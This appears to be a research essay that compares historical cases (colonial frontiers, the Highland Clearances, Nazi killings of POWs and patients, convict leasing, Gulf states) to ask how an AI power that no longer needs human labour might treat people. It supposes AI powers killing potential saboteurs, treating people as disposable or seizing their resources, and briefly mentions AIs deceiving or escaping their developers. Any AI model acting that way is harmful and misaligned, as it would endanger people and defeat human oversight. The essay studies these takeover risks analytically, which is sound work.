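New France, the French colony along the St Lawrence River, is a useful contrast because its economy depended on furs supplied by Native hunters. In 1627 Louis XIII granted the company that ran the colony all of North America from Florida to the Arctic Circle, but in practice the company recognised Native control of the land and tried to attract Indigenous people to its posts and settlements. In 1665 Louis XIV instructed the governor not to take land from its inhabitants on the pretext that it was better or more convenient for the French. The English Hudson's Bay Company, which also relied on furs,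 told its governor not to occupy land without buying it.

Settlers took some land, but Greer finds that the Indigenous population of the St Lawrence Valley grew alongside the French one. Large-scale dispossession began only in the late eighteenth century, as the number of farming settlers grew. It reached the western plains after 1869, as a railway, a wheat boom and a surge of immigrants created demand for land that hunters were using.

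Colonisers who needed native labour could also be murderous. *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (Developing Economics, 2020) quotes Marx, who listed the "enslavement and entombment in mines" of native Americans among the origins of capitalism. A hunter who could take his furs to another buyer was much better off than a captive whom a mine owner could work to death and replace.

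### What the critics leave standing

Wolfe's theory risks being true by definition. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, points out that scholars in the field Wolfe helped found usually count a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became a majority and won independence. That leaves mainly the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whereas most historians also include colonies where settlers remained a privileged minority. If a colony qualifies only when settlers have largely replaced the native population, we should expect all the qualifying colonies to show signs of elimination.

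*Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* (Englert, 2020) argues that settlers have both exploited native people and eliminated them, and have sometimes moved from one to the other. Algeria, South Africa and Mexico all developed mainly by exploiting native labour, although settlers took land there too. In Palestine, the Histadrut, a labour federation founded in 1920, campaigned to exclude Palestinian workers from the economy. *Hebrew Labor without Hebrew Workers* (Englert, 2023) describes how labour shortages and expansion after the founding of Israel in 1948 brought Palestinians into the workforce.

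The Histadrut's campaign also shows that people can be unwanted as workers even when their labour would be useful. Settler workers often had their own reasons to keep native people out, and Englert finds that their movements much more often campaigned for more exclusion and dispossession than for an end to colonial rule.

Even in Australia, Wolfe's model case, cattle owners in the Northern Territory needed Aboriginal labour. Gurindji stockmen there went on strike for equal pay in 1966 and won, with the help of trade unions.

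So whether a colony had settlers does not reliably predict what happened to its native people. A narrower version of Wolfe's claim still holds. When newcomers want land and can use it without the people living there, they lose one of their main reasons to let those people stay. As in the formal model of removal, people whose labour is worthless may still be left alone if nobody wants their land.

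Most of Canada is unsuitable for farming, and settlers have never occupied more than a fraction of it. The main threat to Indigenous land in the north now comes from companies that want timber, minerals, oil or hydroelectric power. These companies can sometimes come to terms with the people they disturb. The Cree of northern Quebec received compensation in the 1970s for land lost to a huge hydroelectric project, and twenty years later they stopped the damming of another river. But the Cree live under a government with courts and voters. Like these companies, an AI power might want minerals and energy more than farmland, so it could want the deserts and northern forests that settlers passed over.

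### Nations between empires

In eastern North America, Native nations had power because they could withhold their help, even where colonists did not want their labour. Britain, France and Spain competed for the region, and none of them could control its interior without Native help. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991), a history of the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815, describes how Native people and the French developed shared customs for trade, diplomacy and settling disputes because neither could force the other to obey.

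Adelman and Aron (1999), in *From borderlands to borders*, extend this kind of explanation to the rest of the continent. They use "borderlands" for contested zones between colonial domains, and object to explaining the differences between frontiers solely by what the colonisers originally wanted. Their objection also challenges Wolfe, because two empires that both wanted land might still treat its inhabitants with care while each feared that the other would recruit them.

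The French gained powerful allies against the English by supplying goods and arbitrating disputes. The Iroquois, whose confederacy lay between the French and British colonies, had great power in treaty talks during the colonial period, according to Commonplace's *Indian Treaties Redux*. Trade explains some of this influence, but British policy in Canada shows that war mattered too. Native allies had earned what Greer calls "a certain respect" because they were needed for imperial defence. As that need faded and settlers gained influence over colonial governments, officials increasingly treated the same nations as a problem that called for protection and assimilation.

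Further south, the United States also had reason to fear Native armies at first. In the 1780s its government wanted to avoid a war, so American troops evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that the evictions did not stop the settlers, and that by 1786 the Haudenosaunee (the Iroquois), Cherokee, Shawnee and others had formed an alliance. The government could not control its own people's demand for land, even though it wanted peace.

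The balance of power changed after the War of 1812, the last war between Britain and the United States. The colonising powers had made treaties because they could not defeat the Native nations, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's history of treaties on the Great Plains. Once white Americans outnumbered them, treaties became a way to acquire land, often by fraud or duress. Congress did not end treaty-making until 1871, after the United States had ratified about 368 treaties, by the count in American Indian magazine's *1871*. But Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, traces the decisive difference in power to the 1820s. Native nations thus kept the legal status of treaty partners for about half a century after they had lost much of the power that had secured it.

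It is hard to tell how much of this loss came from the end of imperial rivalry, because the settler population was growing at the same time. If France and Spain had stayed, Native nations would have had more allies to choose from but would still have faced millions of farmers who wanted land. Some nations on the plains kept their independence until the 1870s, mainly because they were militarily strong and farmers had not yet reached them.

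Rivalry between European empires also did these nations great harm. The empires drew them into deadly wars, and traders brought epidemics and distributed firearms unevenly, which set off cycles of violence far from any European settlement. Some nations became stronger while others were destroyed. Some peoples had little that an empire wanted, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, whom fishers cut off from the coastal resources they depended on.

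### What an ally is worth

A simple calculation shows why rivalry made Native allies more valuable. Suppose an empire would gain V by winning a war, and a nation's help would raise its chance of winning by d. If the nation would otherwise stay neutral, its help is worth

d × V

If it would otherwise join the enemy and lower the empire's chance by the same amount, winning it over is worth

2d × V

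With V at 1,000 and d at 0.05, the empire would pay up to 50 for help from a neutral nation and up to 100 to keep that nation from joining the enemy. Without a rival, there is no war to win, so the nation's military help is worth nothing.

People might have some military worth to rival AI powers even if they contributed very little, because the stakes could be enormous. If the value of winning, V, were 1,000,000 and human help raised the chance of winning by only one in ten thousand, that help would be worth 100, or 200 if people would otherwise help the enemy. But an AI power would not pay 200 for human help if it could get the same advantage by spending 20 on more machines.

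Native warriors were hard to replace because they lived in the interior and knew the country, while Europeans there were few and far from home. An AI power that could build machines near the front and map the land from above would soon overcome the shortage of local forces and knowledge. After that, people might still be useful as saboteurs behind a rival's lines.

An AI power could respond to the threat of sabotage by killing the possible saboteurs instead of paying them, just as governments have often killed civilians who supported guerrillas. An alliance also loses its value when the war ends. Native nations kept their bargaining position for as long as they did partly because the empires fought one war after another and expected to need allies again. A short war between AI powers, followed by a settlement or a complete victory, would give people little time to secure anything lasting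 in return for their help.

### Peoples who live without contact

Some peoples still live in forests beyond the everyday control of any government, and hardly anyone wants their labour. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries. They know that outsiders exist but avoid them, often because of earlier violence or disease. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) places 188 of the groups in South America, six in Asia and two in the Pacific. Brazil has 124. Some groups are whole peoples, such as the Sentinelese of India's Andaman Islands, while others belong to larger tribes that have contact with outsiders.

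Survival International found that nearly all of these groups face threats to their land. Many face several at once.

| Threat | Share of groups affected |
|---|---|
| Logging | Nearly 65 percent |
| Mining | More than 40 percent |
| Drug gangs | More than 30 percent |
| Agribusiness | More than 20 percent |
| Government infrastructure projects | About 19 percent |
| Missionaries | More than one in six |

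Missionaries are the exception in this list because they seek the people, not the land, but contact with them can be just as deadly. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people. Governments have caused similar disasters while claiming to help. From the 1960s to the 1980s, an Indonesian programme forced many of the Hongana Manyawa out of their forest on the island of Halmahera and into settlements. In one settlement of a couple of hundred people, 50 to 60 reportedly died within two months.

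Survival International campaigns for these peoples, so it has a reason to stress their danger. It warns that more than 90 groups will be wiped out within ten years if the activities threatening them continue. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of a separate international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he lacked the information to endorse this forecast, but he agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point. The Associated Press' *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) describes the survey as one of the broadest tallies yet. The number of groups is uncertain because they hide from outsiders and can't be counted in a census.

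These groups partly protect themselves. They avoid strangers, mark their paths with crossed spears, and sometimes attack intruders. They also feed themselves, so they need nothing from outsiders except to be left alone. But they depend on other people to stop bulldozers. International law requires their consent for any activity on their land, and since they cannot give it without contact, Survival International concludes that the law forbids all such activity. Many governents enforce the law poorly or plan projects on the land themselves. Neighbouring Indigenous people watch for and report invaders, Brazilian government agents guard some territories, and campaigners pressure companies. About 500 Hongana Manyawa still live without contact on Halmahera, where companies are mining nickel. One major partner has withdrawn from the project after protests, but the mining continues.

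All these outside protectors are people who help others despite gaining little or nothing from them. For humans to have such protection from AI powers, some of those powers would have to care in a similar way, or at least answer to someone who did.

Rivalry between states can make matters worse for people with no military worth. India plans to build a port, an airport, a power plant, a city and a military base on Great Nicobar Island, home of the mostly uncontacted Shompen. In February 2024, 39 genocide scholars warned the Indian government that the project would amount to genocide. The government defends the project on grounds of "strategic significance and national security". The island's position makes it valuable in a contest between states, but the Shompen have nothing to offer either side.

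## What happened when the same people became more or less useful

New France and California differed in much more than the colonists' demand for native labour, so comparing them cannot show how much that demand mattered. A better test is to compare how rulers treated the same subjects before and after the value of those subjects' work changed. If being needed protects people, rulers should treat them better as their work becomes more valuable and worse as it loses value.

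### Tenants in the Scottish Highlands

A Highland chief's military power once came from his land, because the people who lived on it fought for him. In 1746 the British government defeated the last Jacobite rising, an attempt to restore the Stuart kings, and took firm control of the region. According to Devine (1987), landlords then came to value their estates mainly for the income they produced. Devine surveys the Highland Clearances, the evictions that emptied whole districts between about 1760 and 1860.

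But the loss of military value did not lead straight to eviction. Devine points out that major changes began two decades or more after 1746, and thinks growing demand from British towns for Highland goods did more to start them than this loss did. Landlords also still had some use for fighting men, and raised regiments for the British army by promising land to tenants who enlisted.

The tenants' fate depended partly on how much labour the new products required. In the southern and eastern Highlands, landlords created larger farms that both grew crops and raised animals. These farms needed workers, so many evicted tenants found jobs on them or moved to smallholdings nearby. Devine considers these clearances less harmful than the others.

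On the west coast and the islands, landlords wanted people to make kelp, an alkali produced from seaweed and sold to soap and glass manufacturers. Making it took a great deal of labour, and by 1815 it employed an estimated 25,000 to 30,000 people. Landlords broke up shared farms into small plots for kelp workers and fishermen. According to Wikipedia's *Highland Clearances*, they also successfully petitioned for a law to limit emigration, which led to the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803. Like the Russian servicemen who wanted peasants tied to their estates, the landlords valued their workers and therefore tried to stop them from leaving.

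Sheep farming needed very few people. Farmers thought one shepherd could look after 600 sheep, and the number of sheep in the county of Sutherland rose from about 15,000 in 1811 to 130,000 in 1820. Between about 1810 and 1825, Sutherland's landowners moved 8,000 to 9,000 of the people who had lived on the new pastures to the coast to work in fishing and small industries, rather than simply driving them out.

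From the 1820s there was less work on the coast. Kelp-making collapsed as the chemical industry grew and the government removed the duty on salt, while fishing stagnated and cattle prices fell. The population was still growing, and landlords feared having to feed it when harvests failed. More landlords set out to expel tenants altogether. During the potato famine of 1846 to 1856, many tenants had to choose between eviction and eviction with a paid passage to North America or Australia. Landlords and charities helped an estimated 16,000 people emigrate.

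Sheep farming was already spreading while kelp was profitable, so the profit from sheep can explain why landlords cleared the inland valleys but not why they later stopped resettling people on the coast. The collapse of coastal work explains that better. But the cost of famine relief rose at about the same time, so we can't tell how many evictions would have happened if tenants had become useless but not expensive.

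Poverty made the problem worse, and Devine stresses that the Highlands were very poor long before the evictions. *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* (Dublin Review of Books, 2007) quotes the historian Eric Richards, who calls the clearances the "most rugged and painful" of many attempts to solve the problem of supporting a population on infertile land.

The tenants' past usefulness gave them no rights they could enforce. Most had no lease, and a landlord could evict them with a writ from the local sheriff's court. Some believed they had earned their land through military service, some of it quite recent, but no law recognised the claim. Parliament gave crofters, as the smallholders were called, secure possession of their land in 1886. By then public sympathy for them had grown, although their labour was no longer worth much to their landlords.

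### Soviet prisoners of war

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers within half a year. According to *Soviet prisoners of war*, from the Munich documentation centre nsdoku, the Germans deliberately gave them too little to live on, and 2 million died within a few months. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that almost 5,000 died each day in October 1941.

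USHMM's *Forced Labor Soviet POWs January 1942 through May 1945* explains that Hitler and his generals had expected to win quickly. A government that expects a war to end within months has little reason to keep millions of prisoners fit for work. In November the German army's quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, said that prisoners in the camps who were unfit for work had to starve. The history site Weapons and Warfare, which takes the statement from the historian Christian Streit, adds that many camps separated fit prisoners from unfit ones. The separation made almost no difference at first, because guards often mistreated both groups and worked the fit to exhaustion without enough food.

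In December 1941 a Soviet counterattack drove the Germans back from Moscow, and it became clear that Germany would need labour for a long war. The German authorities began trying to reduce deaths among Soviet prisoners that month, but succeeded only in the spring of 1942. They put many prisoners to work in armaments factories. More than a million died from forced labour before the war ended. Germany captured 5.7 million Soviet soldiers in all.

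About 60 percent of the first 3.35 million prisoners died within months. About 3.7 million prisoners either survived this period or were ones the Germans captured later. If a million of them died, that is about 27 percent over roughly three years. This comparison is rough because it ignores how long each prisoner spent in captivity and doesn't account for those who escaped or went free, but correcting for these would not remove so large a fall in the death rate.

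This fall in deaths probably had other causes besides the need for labour. Cold and epidemics had killed many prisoners during the winter, so deaths would probably have fallen in the spring anyway. Many of the weakest prisoners had already died, and the army was no longer taking in millions of new ones within a few months.

Even when Germany wanted their work, prisoners remained in great danger. Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war* describes chronic hunger, hard labour and a lack of medical care, which kept the death rate high. In 1941 and 1942, German security police also searched the camps for Jews and Soviet political officers, took them away and murdered them, even if they were fit for work.

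### Patients whom doctors judged unable to work

War changed so much at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of labour on the prisoners' survival. The Nazi killing of psychiatric patients allows a closer comparison, because officials chose among many patients at the same time and the patients' files recorded how well each one worked.

The programme, known as Aktion T4 after its office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, gassed 70,273 people in 1940 and 1941. *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule* (Hohendorf, 2016) describes the procedure. Institutions filled in a one-page form for each patient in certain groups. Three medical experts then read copies of the form and marked a red plus for death or a blue minus for survival, and a senior expert made the final decision. One item on the form was the patient's work. Officials distinguished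 "productive" work, such as gardening or peeling vegetables, from "mechanical" tasks, such as plucking horsehair.

Hohendorf and four colleagues (2002) examined the files of 185 victims. More than half had done no work, and only 5 percent had done productive work. But these figures do not show that working saved anyone, because productive patients may have been just as rare among the survivors.

*Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer* (Bremer, 2025) provides the missing comparison for one asylum in central Germany. It compares 232 patients aged up to 21 whom the programme killed with 110 who were still alive when its last transport left the asylum in July 1941.

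| How staff described the patient | Killed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Did productive work | 5.6 percent | 35.5 percent |
| Quiet, or did mechanical work | 40.5 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Did no work and needed much care | 27.2 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Too young to judge, or not recorded | 26.7 percent | 40.0 percent |

Patients seem to have gained little protection from being quiet or doing simple tasks, and more from living with a foster family, where they worked on a farm or in a workshop. Among those aged 16 to 21, 47 percent of the survivors had lived with such families, compared with 7 percent of those killed. Staff rarely judged the work of children under ten. The most important criterion for these children was whether doctors thought they could be educated, which Bremer interprets as a forecast of how useful they would become.

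Bremer's figures come from one asylum with incomplete records, and she did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Staff's judgments of a patient's work may also have depended on whether they liked the patient. Three young people with good work records apparently died because staff found them disruptive, and Bremer could not explain why the programme killed some others with favourable records. Of the 110 patients who survived until July 1941, 27 died in the asylum before the war ended, and Bremer concludes that staff deliberately killed many of them.

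Research on adults supports the same conclusion. Hohendorf reports that, according to the victims' files, a lack of productive work was the decisive criterion. T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, from the programme's memorial site, adds that whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference. If the regime had chosen victims mainly to improve the nation's genes, as it claimed to be doing, patients with hereditary illnesses should have been in more danger than others who worked equally well. The organisers also revised their procedure after the early transports had taken many fit patients, and sent doctors to some institutions to choose victims more precisely.

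Patients' ability to work therefore helps to explain which of them the programme killed, but not why Germany had such a programme. Other countries also had patients who could not work, but did not build gas chambers to kill them. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published an argument for killing people whose lives they considered worthless. Hoche called some patients "ballast existences" and complained of the national wealth spent on their care. This thinking made a patient's inability to work a reason to kill them. The programme also killed Jewish patients solely because of their descent, mostly without the normal selection procedure.

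### Workers whom employers did not own

The comparison between slavery and convict leasing in the American South is different because the work stayed valuable while how much a worker's death cost the employer changed. Slave owners lost property when an enslaved person died, so they had a financial reason to keep people alive, though not to spare them whippings or the sale of their children. United States censuses counted about 1.2 million enslaved people in 1810 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Congress had banned their import from 1808, so births must have greatly outnumbered deaths.

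After the Civil War, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery except as a punishment for crime. Southern states leased prisoners, most of them Black, to mines, railways and plantations. *One Dies, Get Another* (Brinkley 1999), a review of Matthew Mancini's history of the system, explains that if an employer can replace a worker for nothing, any money he spends on keeping that worker healthy reduces his profit. *Convict Leasing in the South*, from Who Built America?, likewise notes that an employer whose convict died just rented another.

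Leased convicts in Alabama died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing, and Brinkley reports that a quarter of all Black leased convicts died in 1873. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System* reports extremely high death rates among prisoners working on the railways, and says nearly all of the state's leased convicts were in coal mines by the 1880s. Mines and railways were more dangerous than most farms, so we should not attribute the whole difference in death rates between convicts and enslaved people to ownership.

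An example with invented numbers shows how much replacement costs can matter. Suppose an employer who treats a worker decently makes 10 a year from him for many years. If he works the man to death instead, he makes 20 a year, but only for two years. If a replacement costs 30, he has 10 left from the 40 he makes every two years, or 5 a year, which is less than he would make by treating the worker decently. But if the state supplies replacements for free, he keeps the full 20 a year and brutality becomes more profitable, even though the workers are no more or less productive than before.

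The price of enslaved people did not always give owners enough reason to keep them alive. For much of the eighteenth century, Caribbean sugar planters could buy replacements from slave ships, and deaths on their estates commonly outnumbered births. Owners had more reason to keep enslaved people alive where replacements were expensive.

Alabama's government also gained from the convicts' work. Leasing provided 10 percent of the state's revenue in 1883 and 73 percent in 1898. Alabama did not need to keep any particular prisoner alive, because its courts could convict someone else. A simple reading of Olson overlooks this and predicts that a government so dependent on a group's labour would look after it. In Georgia, average prison sentences grew much longer while leasing was in use.

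Employers valued convicts for more than what they produced. In Tennessee, a coal company admitted that it used them mainly to break strikes and weaken unions. Free miners there had earned $1.25 per ton of coal, but only $0.50 where convicts worked. Race also influenced who did the most dangerous work. Texas sent its Black prisoners to sugar plantations and gave white and Latino prisoners less hazardous jobs, even though employers could replace any of them.

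Brinkley attributes the end of leasing mainly to political reforms that made employers bid for convicts, until convicts cost about as much as free workers. The higher prices removed the employers' profit, but states put the prisoners to work on chain gangs instead, where their lives were still short and brutal.

### Workers whom rulers killed although they needed them

Nazi Germany was short of labour for much of the war, yet it killed Jews who could have worked. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the German commissioner for the Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked the ministry responsible for the occupied east whether he should have all the Jews in his territory killed regardless of economic needs, including the army's need for skilled workers in its arms factories. The ministry replied in December that economic considerations should not count. Over two days in November 1943, German forces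 shot more than 40,000 Jews in and around the Lublin district of occupied Poland, many of them workers in camps that supplied the war effort.

Being able to work did keep some Jews alive for longer. At Auschwitz, SS doctors sent many new arrivals straight to the gas chambers and selected others for forced labour, and some of these workers survived the war. But the regime still intended to kill them, and their usefulness usually only postponed their murder. Nazi leaders counted the deaths of Jews as a gain in itself and were willing to give up a great deal of labour for it. Cross-country studies find more killing under exclusionary ideologies, and that finding fits this case better than an explanation based on economic output.

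A ruler could destroy workers he wanted without hating them. From the 1570s, Spain forced Andean villages to send about a seventh of their adult men, in rotation, to work in mines, including the silver mines of Potosí in what is now Bolivia. The mines could not have operated as they did without native workers. But the villages had raised these men and had to send others when they died, so a mine owner lost little when they died. Epidemics and flight from the labour draft also emptied the villages, so it is hard to say how many people the mines killed.

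Because the Spanish crown taxed the villages, it had more reason than a mine owner to preserve them. But it also wanted silver immediately, and it kept the labor draft for more than two centuries. So a ruler with a long-term interest in a population may still sacrifice part of it when he needs the revenue and other people control the work.

In *Extractive Labor*, Scarritt asks why colonial rulers killed the workers they depended on. Like Englert, he rejects the sharp contrast between eliminating a people and exploiting its labour. He compares early Peru with what became the United States, and argues that colonial elites wanted permanent inequality and used race to mark some workers as disposable. This helps to explain why employers could treat whole peoples as replaceable, whereas a purely economic account has to assume the supply of forced workers rather than explain it.

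In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908, officials and companies forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They took hostages, burned villages, and had people shot or mutilated when a village delivered too little. Estimates of the death toll vary widely because nobody had taken a census before the rubber boom. Disease and hunger killed many people, and forced labour contributed to both by driving villagers from their homes and leaving them little time to grow food.

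The colony also had reason to extract rubber quickly, because collectors often destroyed the wild vines and growers in Asia were planting rubber trees that would soon provide a cheaper supply. Agents could earn more by delivering more rubber, and most did not expect to spend their lives in the villages they emptied. They had the short time horizon that Olson associated with roving bandits, even though the colony had a single ruler with no rival inside it.

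### Being useful for a limited time

These cases suggest that a ruler's need for labour mostly affects which people he spares and how much he will spend on them. It does not determine what he is willing to do to the rest. Highland landlords and T4 officials both considered people in their charge a burden, but the landlords evicted their tenants while the officials had patients killed. The difference in economic value between a crofter without work and a patient without work cannot explain this. The landlords lived under laws against murder and did not belong to a movement that wanted unproductive people dead.

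An AI power might find people easy to replace even if it had no wish to kill them as an end in itself. If it needed ordinary human labour in only a few places, it could draw on billions of people and would lose little when any one of them died.

How long a ruler wants the work also matters. In the invented example, suppose the employer cannot replace his workers but will need them for only three more years. Treating a worker decently brings the employer 30, while working him to death brings 40 in the first two years. If the employer needed the work for five years, decent treatment would bring 50 and working him to death still only 40. The employer with the shorter need chooses brutality even if he expects to live for another century.

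People doing temporary work therefore have little reason to be reassured by Thompson's patient AI. An AI power might need them to build and maintain machines that would later do their jobs. The sooner it expected to have those machines, the less it would gain from keeping its human workers healthy, educated or willing to have children.

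## People who are supported although nobody needs their work

Hundreds of millions of people live on the work of others, and most of them live fairly well. Retired people in rich countries often draw pensions for twenty years. Some severely disabled people who will never hold a job receive expensive care all their lives. In the richest oil states, citizens receive salaries and cash from governments that could hire foreigners to do most of their work. These cases are evidence against the idea that rulers neglect or harm people whose work they can do without.

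### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and migrants make up about 95 percent of Qatar's workforce. Building sites, ports and hospitals would close without these workers, but most gas production would probably continue if the citizens stopped working.

Yet the citizens receive most of the benefits. Roughly four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the government, which uses its payroll partly to share out oil revenue. In 2011, the year of the Arab uprisings, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free staple foods, and Qatar raised the pay of citizens in government jobs by 60 percent. Qatar's minimum wage, which has covered migrants since 2021, is 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and housing. Migrants cannot vote, hardly ever become citizens, and usually need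 an employer to sponsor their stay.

The migrants are in a weak position, much like leased convicts in Alabama, because the country needs builders but not any particular builder, and many more are willing to come. Citizens don't have to be useful, because membership entitles them to a share, and in Qatar membership normally passes from father to child.

Membership is secure only as long as the ruler is willing to recognise it. Kuwait has about 100,000 stateless residents, the Bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations without receiving citizens' benefits. In 2024 the emir suspended parliament, and the government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage. Officials say they are correcting fraud and illegal dual nationality, but the removals also leave fewer people with a claim to oil revenue.

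Gulf rulers probably also need something from their citizens. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for the following decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small entourage kept most of the money.

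Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats each ruler faced. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power during a Marxist rebellion in the province of Dhofar and had to buy the loyalty of people whom the rebels might recruit, even though Omanis mattered little as taxpayers. Fear of the population does not always have this effect. It seems to have led Mobutu to let the Congo's roads decay. An AI power that nobody could overthrow would not have Qaboos's reason to build clinics.

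### Does oil make governments worse?

Political scientists disagree about how common Equatorial Guinea's experience is. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those most dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil lets a government keep taxes low, so people demand less say in how it spends money, and that oil money also pays for more police and soldiers. He also suggested that oil wealth might not bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

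Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, some of them from 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and if anything became more democratic.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014, using the same data, that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s. Until then foreign companies had kept much of the profit, and governments took it over when they nationalised the industry. If this is right, oil hinders democracy when the money goes directly to the ruler, which is also how an AI power would receive the output of its machines. But the period since the 1970s is short, and many of the big producers are neighbours in the Middle East that may have stayed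 autocratic for other reasons.

Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the problem. When it found oil in the 1960s, it had been an independent and stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

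Norway still needs its people's work, however. Most adults have jobs, and oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue. Norway does show that voters who already control a government can keep control of a windfall. People ruled by an AI power would have lost that control before the windfall arrived.

### What protects pensioners and disabled people

Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, spend on average about 8 percent of national income on public pensions and about 2 percent on benefits and services for people who are disabled, sick or injured at work. Italy spends about 16 percent on pensions alone. Support is not generous everywhere, and in South Korea about 40 percent of people over 65 live on less than half the median income.

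Retired people vote more reliably than the young, so a government that cuts their pensions risks losing office. This protection would disappear under an AI power that held no elections, or none that could remove it. But votes can't fully explain support even now, because people with the most severe intellectual disabilities are also supported, though they rarely vote and are too few to decide elections.

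Many of these people have relatives who do vote and provide much of their care. Politicians and judges have ageing parents too. An AI power would have no human relatives, unless it came to regard its developers or users as family.

Working people also have a self-interested reason to support pensions. A thirty-year-old worker who pays for other people's pensions expects to draw one later, and anyone could be disabled by a stroke tomorrow. An AI system does not age as people do, but it might expect newer systems to make it obsolete, and one defence of human property depends on that expectation.

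Pensioners also have legal rights, but these may be weaker than they look. Ephram Nestor moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid into Social Security, the public pension system, for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1960 by five votes to four, ruling that workers have no property right in future benefits. Nestor's past work and contributions therefore did not protect his pension once he was no longer a member of American society.

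Someone profoundly disabled from birth whose family is dead benefits from none of these motives. The strangers who pay for that person's care know they will never be in the same position, though a child of theirs might be. Most of them probably pay because they think it would be wrong not to. Moral concern can fail, as it did among the officials of Aktion T4, who lived in a country with pensions, courts and families. But it does not require a human ruler, so an AI power could have it too if training had instilled it.

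### Retiring among machines

Some economists and lawyers think people wouldn't need AIs to have moral concern for them if both lived under the same law. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and a place where nobody will rob or kill them. The locals' other values matter much less. Hanson thinks that if robots kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves, people's "retirement income" would buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

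*Chalmers Reply #2*, also by Hanson, applies the idea to successive generations. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI and every system it later created would always have benign values. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which each generation pays the next to keep particular loyalties.

Hanson's retired people live on what they own, whereas most public pensions come from taxes on people who are still working. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of its wealth. Even if their property were perfectly secure, they would have almost nothing once their work had lost its value, unless somebody first gave them land, shares or an income.

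Others want to give property to the AIs as well. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes letting AI agents own themselves and make contracts. Agents with their own goals could then pursue them openly and would have less reason to deceive people or escape. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest a new kind of company that AIs would run and people would own. An AI that depended on the company's computers and money would have a reason to avoid fines. Fines work only while a court can collect them, and a court could not collect them from an AI power with an army.

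Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to show why AIs with such rights might prefer peace. In their model, if only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. But if AIs can make enforceable contracts, each side earns 3 from every round of trade, and after 1,667 rounds it has earned more than 5,000.

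Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and remark that including it would generally just mean that peace needed more rounds. That is too optimistic. If a unit received in the next round is worth δ today, an endless series of trades is worth

3/(1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one round a day the condition is mild, since an AI could meet it while valuing a unit received a year from now at only about 0.8 today. With one round a year, only an extremely patient AI would meet it.

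A more serious limit is that people must have something AIs want to trade for. People could sell resources, but only until they had sold them all. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then fail unless human work was still worth something to AIs. Like Thompson, they hope comparative advantage will keep it valuable, at least while AIs are short of computer chips and not of energy, which people also need. Their argument therefore applies only to people who are useful to AIs, and leaves open what would happen to the rest.

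Fear of war could still protect people who had nothing to sell. Suppose, as Salib and Goldstein do, that a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more. But if the AI is 99 percent sure to win and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI can expect 98 percent from fighting, and people can get no more than about 2 percent from a settlement. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, 2 percent would be twenty times everything the world now produces. But both the damage and the human chance of winning could fall much closer to zero, and the share people could get would fall with them.

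### Why AIs might respect owners who do nothing

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, supposes that people have stopped working and live entirely on income from what they own. He argues that AIs would still leave them alone, because an AI that saw others seize human property would fear for its own.

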